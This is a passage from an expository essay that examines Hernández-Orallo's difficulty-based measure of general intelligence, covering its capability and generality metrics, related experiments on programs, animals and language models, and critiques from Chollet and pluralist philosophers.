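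The additive argument is also less useful at the scale of a real test. Hernández-Orallo accepts that two machines may produce very different difficulty scales, and that this affects weak agents most. A translator between two ordinary programming languages usually takes thousands of bits, so the theorem places no useful limit on how much difficulties below 200, the range he considers sufficient for real tests, can differ between machines. The actual differences may be much smaller than the theorem allows, but an examiner would have to check this for the tasks used.

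For practical tests, Hernández-Orallo recommends methods that psychologists already use to reduce bias. An examiner can use an apparatus that is new to every subject, or set problems that combine abstract and unfamiliar elements. These methods may make a comparison fairer, but they don't identify a correct reference machine.

### Whether even weights are arbitrary

Equal weights need a justification as much as the Legg–Hutter weights do. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* rejects Occam's razor as a justification for the Legg–Hutter weights, but one could equally ask why a 10-bit difficulty should count exactly as much as a 100-bit one.

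Hernández-Orallo recognises that critics can call his distribution arbitrary because it doesn't describe the tasks that any species meets. He replies that people don't all face the same set of tasks. Many intelligence tests use abstract puzzles for this reason, including Raven's matrices, in which the test-taker completes a pattern of shapes. He adds that restricting a test to one kind of task encourages developers to build systems that specialise in it. This is a good argument for including varied tasks, but it doesn't show that difficulties should count equally.

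Hernández-Orallo argues for equal weights on the grounds that an examiner should give hard problems more weight than easy ones, or at least no less. Equal weights meet the minimum requirement. The C-test formula also allowed harder questions to count for more, and the theory does not rule that out here.

Giving difficulties equal weight also depends on the scale used to measure them. Suppose agent P solves half the tasks at every difficulty up to 20, and agent Q solves all the tasks up to 9. If difficulty is measured in bits, P scores 10 and Q scores 9. If we replace difficulty h with log₂(1 + h) and give equal lengths of the new scale equal weight, P scores about 2.2 and Q about 3.3. Hernández-Orallo acknowledges that such changes alter the area under the curve, and he prefers scales with a unit that can be added. Bits are a reasonable choice because each extra bit doubles the number of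 candidate programs in a blind search, but someone who doesn't think of difficulty as search has less reason to accept them.

### The no-free-lunch theorems

Equal weighting can also make a measure useless. If all possible problems counted equally, the no-free-lunch theorems would apply and no agent could be more generally intelligent than another.

Hibbard proved a version of this for tests of intelligence and later published it in *Bias and No Free Lunch in Formal Measures of Intelligence* (2011). He considers tasks with a fixed number of internal states, in which no state recurs, and gives all tasks of the same size equal weight. For every task that gives a certain reward for an action in some state, another task differs only in the reward it gives there. The agent can't tell the two apart beforehand, and it never returns to that state to use what it has learned. Every agent therefore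 gets the average of the possible rewards.

Policy-general intelligence avoids this result because it gives equal weight to solutions of the same length rather than to tasks of the same size. Suppose an agent must press a left or right button 20 times in a prescribed sequence, without hints. There are about a million sequences, and each deterministic agent gets exactly one of them right. If all the sequences count equally, all these agents have the same score.

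Under scheme C, the order "left every time" might have a 5-bit solution. At most 31 other solutions share that difficulty, so an agent that always presses left scores at least 1/32. A typical patternless order takes about 20 bits to specify and shares its difficulty with up to a million others, so an agent that produces it scores about a millionth. The scores differ because a patterned order no longer has the same weight as a scrambled version of it.

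In *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning*, Lattimore and Hutter (2011) give the same kind of response to the no-free-lunch theorems. They argue that a universal preference for simplicity lets one algorithm succeed in all interesting domains, although people often cite the theorems to show that good algorithms need specialised knowledge. Hernández-Orallo likewise concludes that some agents can be better than others in general under policy-general intelligence.

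However, the problem can return within a single difficulty. Nearly all the button tasks have difficulties of around 20 bits, and those with patternless orders have roughly equal weights. No agent can solve more than one of them, so success at that difficulty hardly distinguishes one agent from another. Agents can do better in tasks that give feedback early enough to use. How well the high difficulties separate good learners from bad ones therefore depends on how often the simplest tasks for a long solution give such feedback, which the even weighting of solutions doesn't determine.

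## Capability, generality and what measurement by difficulty has found

Policy-general intelligence is the area under a curve, and curves with very different shapes can have the same area. Suppose one agent solves every task up to difficulty 10 and nothing harder, while another solves half the tasks at every difficulty up to 20. Both score 10. A task's difficulty is enough to predict whether the first agent will solve it, but the second agent is as likely to fail a trivial task as one of difficulty 20.

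### Capability and spread

In 2018 Hernández-Orallo proposed reporting two numbers instead of one. Capability, Ψ, is the area itself. Generality describes how nearly the agent solves everything up to some difficulty and nothing beyond it. If ψ(h) is the agent's success rate at difficulty h, the definitions are

Ψ = ∫ ψ(h) dh

M = ∫ h · ψ(h) dh

spread = √(2M − Ψ²)

generality = 1 / spread

M, the first moment of the curve, adds up the difficulties of the agent's successes, so M/Ψ is their average difficulty. If the curve is a step, this average is half the capability, so 2M equals Ψ² and the spread is zero. Replacing successes on easy tasks with the same number on harder ones leaves Ψ unchanged but increases both M and the spread.

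| Agent | Ψ | M | Spread | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solves everything up to 10 and nothing harder | 10 | 50 | 0 | infinite |
| Solves half the tasks at every difficulty up to 20 | 10 | 100 | 10 | 0.1 |
| Fails everything up to 10 and solves everything from 10 to 20 | 10 | 150 | 14.1 | 0.07 |

The integrals treat difficulty as continuous. An examiner who adds up whole bits gets an M of 55 for the first agent and a spread of about 3.2. To get a spread of zero, the examiner has to place each bit at its midpoint, so that tasks of difficulty 1 count as 0.5.

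Generality does not measure how difficult a task an agent can solve. A program that solves every task up to difficulty 1 and none above it is also infinitely general. Shifting a step curve to the right raises capability without changing the spread, so in principle agents can become more capable without becoming more specialised.

Generality also depends on the unit of difficulty, since doubling every difficulty halves the generality. A normalised version avoids this. It runs from −1 for an agent that solves only the hardest tasks, through 0 for a flat curve, to 1 for a step-shaped curve. But it requires a maximum difficulty, and the choice affects the result. The second agent in the table has a normalised generality of 0 on a test that stops at 20. If the examiner adds tasks with difficulties up to 40 and the agent fails them all, its normalised generality rises above 0, although the agent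 has not changed.

### The cost of hard tasks

Hernández-Orallo, who uses M to measure effort, argues that an agent with limited resources should cover the easy tasks first. If an agent already solves everything up to difficulty 10, adding all the tasks between 10 and 11 takes 10.5 units of effort and raises its capability by 1. Using the same effort to learn a speciality, such as a tenth of the tasks from difficulty 10 to 17.6, would raise its capability by only 0.76.

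The real difference may be much larger, because M assumes that effort grows in proportion to difficulty. Consider an agent that stores a separate solution for every task. There are about 2^h programs of length h, and each takes up h bits, so storing all of them up to length Ψ requires

Σ h · 2^h = (Ψ − 1) · 2^(Ψ+1) + 2 bits

This comes to 18,434 bits for a capability of 10 and 39,845,890 bits for a capability of 20. Storing half the solutions up to length 20 also gives a capability of 10, but it takes about 20 million bits, over a thousand times as much as storing all the solutions up to length 10. The calculation assumes that the solutions share no code, and it leaves out the code that recognises each task and picks the right solution.

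An agent that searches for solutions needs far less storage but more time. Hernández-Orallo puts the expected number of search steps at 2^(Ψ/2), or 1,024 for a capability of 20. He averages the difficulties, which here are logarithms of numbers of steps, and converts the average back into steps, which gives a geometric mean. The arithmetic mean over difficulties from 0 to 20 is (2^20 − 1)/(20 ln 2), or about 75,600 steps. Half the tasks take fewer than 1,024 steps, but those between difficulty 19 and 20 account for half of the total steps.

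The correction strengthens Hernández-Orallo's argument. If we count effort in search steps, the effort needed to cover every task between difficulty 10 and 11 raises capability by only about 0.35 when the agent spends it on a tenth of the tasks instead.

However, the argument assumes that all difficulties are equally likely, the weighting policy-general intelligence already uses. Hernández-Orallo acknowledges that specialising helps an animal whose environment keeps presenting the same hard problem. The argument therefore shows what kind of agent would score well for its size, but it isn't independent evidence that the weighting is right.

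### Video games and cellular automata

Whether existing agents are general is an empirical question. At the start of the twentieth century, the psychologist Charles Spearman found that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. He also found that this tendency was weaker among abler people. The average correlation between tests was 0.78 in a group of low ability and 0.47 in a group of normal ability. In 2019 Hernández-Orallo looked for both patterns in machines.

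His first experiment used the results of 23 programs from a 2015 competition in general video-game playing. Each program had played five levels in each of 49 games, with five attempts at each level. The average correlation between the 245 levels was only 0.106, so a program's success in one game only weakly predicted its success in another.

Hernández-Orallo also wanted to compare strong and weak programs on games that suited their ability, so he needed a measure of difficulty. The level numbers were almost uncorrelated with average success (−0.03), and he instead defined a level's difficulty as 1 minus the average success of all 23 programs. On this scale, the correlations seemed to rise slightly among the stronger programs, but the trend was statistically significant for only two of the six group sizes he tried. Difficulty defined this way depends on which programs enter the competition,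 because each weak program lowers the average success and makes the games look harder.

The second experiment is closer to the theory. Its tasks are elementary cellular automata, rows of cells that each contain a 0 or a 1. At every step, a rule sets each cell's new value from its current value and those of its two neighbours. Hernández-Orallo used all 256 possible rules. The agent occupies one cell in a ring of 21. It sees the two neighbouring cells, can move, and can change the cell it is on. It earns more reward when there are more 1s around it. Each agent is a program in a language with six instructions and no loops, so in principle one can list every program up to a given length.

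He drew 400 programs at random, each between 1 and 20 instructions long. The average correlation between tasks was 0.125, but perhaps only because programs that write 1s do well under most rules. He therefore reversed the goal in half the tasks, so that agents had to surround themselves with 0s, and let the agents sense whether their last reward had been high. With 256 programs, the correlation then fell to 0.004.

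For these tasks Hernández-Orallo defined difficulty as the length of the shortest acceptable program, as the theory requires. When he gave more able programs harder tasks, the correlations rose very slightly with ability. Neither experiment showed the decline in correlations that Spearman had found among more able people, although Hernández-Orallo notes that the agents may have been too weak for a decline to appear.

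The difficulty estimates in the second experiment are rough. Hernández-Orallo tried 400 random programs on each task instead of listing them all, so he obtained only upper limits on difficulty. If the lengths were evenly spread, he tried about 20 programs of each length, although there are 216 possible programs with three instructions. He also set each task's threshold so that the best tenth of agents passed. About 40 of the 400 programs would then be acceptable on any task, and the shortest of those is likely to be very short, so many tasks probably had nearly the same difficulty. The experiment measured correlations between tasks and did not measure any agent's policy-general intelligence.

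### People, animals and machines

In 2021, Hernández-Orallo and four colleagues calculated capability and generality for individual people, animals and machines. The table shows the tests for which they could derive difficulty from the problems themselves.

| Test | Subjects | Basis of difficulty | Normalised generality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letter series | 48 people, 12 programs | Levin's Kt of the series | 0.45 on average for people |
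| Collecting dots in a maze | 496 people | Features of the maze, such as its size | 0.31 on average |
| Recognising distorted images | People, macaques, 6 neural networks | Amount of distortion | Highest for people |
| Remembering odours | 10 rats | Number of odours to remember | Close to 0 for most rats |
| Classifying irises | 419 machine-learning classifiers | Share of similar flowers that belong to other species | 0.75 on average |

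Only the letter series from the C-test have a difficulty based on their solutions, so only they bear directly on policy-general intelligence. The other tests base difficulty on features that seem likely to make a task harder, except for chess and several collections of video games, where the researchers had no such features and derived difficulty from the results of other players.

The letter series show why it is useful to measure generality as well as capability. Two programs built around arithmetic progressions had capabilities between 11 and 12 but were less general than most of the people. They solved some difficult series of the kind they were built for and missed easy series of other kinds. In the image test, people and macaques always had a success rate above 0.6 on the least distorted images, but none of the networks did.

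The researchers found little sign that more capable subjects were less general. The correlation between capability and normalised generality was 0.03 in the mazes, 0.36 among people in the letter series and 0.92 in the image test, though the last figure may be due to a narrow range of difficulties. The correlation was clearly negative only for the iris classifiers, and only with the measure of difficulty shown in the table.

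A low generality can mean that an agent is erratic or that the difficulty scale is wrong. Earlier researchers had assumed that a rat remembers odours almost perfectly up to some limit and fails beyond it. The rats' nearly flat curves suggest that there is no such limit, or that the number of odours isn't what makes the test hard for a rat. The difficulty scale for the mazes may also be wrong, since 13 per cent of the people had a generality below 0, meaning they did worse on easier mazes than on harder ones.

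### From one difficulty to eighteen demands

Hernández-Orallo's more recent work, including a 2025 paper of which he is a senior author, replaces the single measure of difficulty with a set of scales. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) rates each test question on 18 demands. Eleven are cognitive, such as logical reasoning and modelling other minds, and five concern knowledge. The last two are how unusual the question is and how long it takes to answer. Each scale starts at 0 and has no upper limit, although the guidelines describe levels only up to "5 or above".

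OpenAI's language model GPT-4o rated 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks. Its ratings had an average correlation of 0.86 with levels that five people had agreed on. The researchers then gave the questions to 15 language models and drew a characteristic curve for each model on each scale. To keep other demands from distorting a curve, they used only questions on which no other demand was higher than the one being measured.

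A model's ability on a scale is the difficulty level at which it succeeds half the time. If its success rate plotted against difficulty forms a smooth S-shaped curve, this equals the area under the curve. Meta's Llama-3.1-405B had an ability of 4.3 in knowledge of the natural sciences and answered 62 per cent of the relevant questions correctly. Including each of the 699 hardest questions 500 times would reduce its accuracy to below 40 per cent but leave its ability at 4.3.

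The ratings also help predict whether a model will answer a particular question correctly. Zhou and colleagues trained a simple predictor for each model, using a question's ratings on the 18 demands and a measure of how hard its answer is to guess. When comparing a question the model got right with one it got wrong, the predictors gave the first a higher chance of success 84 per cent of the time on familiar kinds of question, 81 per cent on new tasks and 75 per cent on new benchmarks. Guessing would achieve 50 per cent. A language model trained to make the same predictions from the text of the questions did equally well on familiar kinds of question but worse on new tasks, at 79 per cent.

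Like the earlier theory, this method plots success against difficulty, measures ability as the area under the curve, and gives each system a score that doesn't depend on which others take the test. Its scale for length uses the logarithm of the time a competent person would need, which corresponds to the logarithm of running time in the earlier theory.

In this approach, people define the levels of each scale in words, and a language model applies them. It no longer uses the length of the shortest solution, so it also drops the reference machine and the even weighting of solutions. It can therefore rate thousands of questions for which nobody could calculate a solution length, but the scales now depend on human ideas about what is difficult. The authors accept that all such classifications reflect a particular culture.

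The method also drops generality as a separate result and yields only abilities. The researchers fit each curve with a function that can only fall as difficulty rises, and they fix it near zero at level 20. A model that failed easy questions and solved hard ones would therefore get a poorly fitting curve instead of a low generality. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026) noted in the *Nature* version of the work, published under the same title, that researchers could use the ability profiles to study generality. A later paper, *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026), uses the same 18 scales in work on measuring propensities, meaning how AI systems tend to behave rather than what they can do.

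### Skill and the ability to acquire it

François Chollet, who created the ARC puzzles for testing AI, objects to measuring intelligence by success on tasks. He argued in 2019 that intelligence is the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills, given its built-in knowledge and its experience. An agent that contains 40 million bits of stored solutions may have the same capability as one that works them out itself. In Chollet's view, the first agent's skill reflects the work of its developers.

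One reply is that storing solutions soon becomes impractical. Every solution up to length 50 would take up about 10^17 bits, so an agent that was both general and capable at that level would almost certainly have to find solutions rather than remember them. This reply is convincing if the test covers all kinds of tasks. But a real test contains a small sample, and developers can prepare for the kinds of tasks they expect, as the programs built around arithmetic progressions show.

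Defining difficulty as search effort doesn't answer Chollet's objection either, because it uses the same standard search for every agent. Two agents that solve the same tasks get the same score, even if one needed a thousand times as much training. The cap on a short learner's score makes matters worse from Chollet's point of view, because it limits the agents that start with the least.

An examiner could instead make learning part of the task by giving every agent an unfamiliar problem and a fixed number of attempts. Hernández-Orallo and his colleagues discussed this in 2021, pointing out that difficulty would then depend on how much training the agent received and which skills it already had. They left the details to future research. Chollet's definition faces a similar problem, since measuring efficiency requires knowing what a system started with and what it has experienced. Success on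 a task is easier to observe and is often what prospective users need to know.

### Whether one scale fits all minds

Chollet still believes that very different systems can be compared by a common standard. *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research* (Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard, 2025) classes both him and Hernández-Orallo as realists, who regard intelligence as a single capacity measurable in any system. Pluralists think that there are many kinds of intelligence, each tied to a particular environment, and that ranking them makes no sense.

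Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, accept that some systems can achieve more goals in more environments than others, but argue that there is no principled way to classify and weight the goals and environments. One formula might give a system an intelligence of 3.56, while an equally plausible formula gives a very different result. They expect AI systems to combine superhuman abilities with surprising failures, even within one field, so the choice of formula will matter a great deal.

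Policy-general intelligence avoids part of this problem because it doesn't need a list of fields. It orders all tasks by the length of their solutions, and an agent with a strange mixture of successes and failures would have low generality. But the measure still depends on the choice of reference machine, which matters most for agents with such uneven results, the kind Chilson and Schwitzgebel have in mind.

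Solution length may also be a poor measure of what people find difficult. Chilson and Schwitzgebel mention that people can't calculate a hundred digits of pi in their heads. A short program can do it quickly, so the task counts as easy by solution length. Recognising objects in a cluttered room comes naturally to people but probably requires a much longer program. On this scale, people may therefore fail easy tasks and solve hard ones. Hernández-Orallo could reply that a universal measure should be able to reveal this, but it would then be hard to claim that the scale measures difficulty for every kind of mind.

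Pluralists go further and deny that different creatures face the same tasks. Oldenburg and colleagues discuss desert ants, which find their way home by tracking the distance and direction they have travelled. This works well in a featureless desert but would work badly in a forest. A realist would say that ants and people have different ways of solving the same abstract problem, finding a path. A pluralist would answer that only an outside observer sees a common problem.

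Oldenburg and colleagues point out a problem with this version of pluralism. If every successful adaptation counts as intelligence, then every surviving species is intelligent and the word no longer distinguishes anything. An examiner can also give two agents the same task and compare their results without settling what an ant is really doing. It is harder to decide whether the average of many such results should be called intelligence.

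The results for language models support the more moderate critics. Zhou and colleagues found that larger models had more knowledge, while models trained to reason step by step did better at logic and mathematics, even when they were small. A single score would hide this difference. By using 18 scales, Hernández-Orallo and his co-authors accept in practice that one scale of difficulty isn't enough to explain what these systems can do. They still apply the same scales to every system, which strict pluralists would reject, but they don't combine the 18 abilities into one number.
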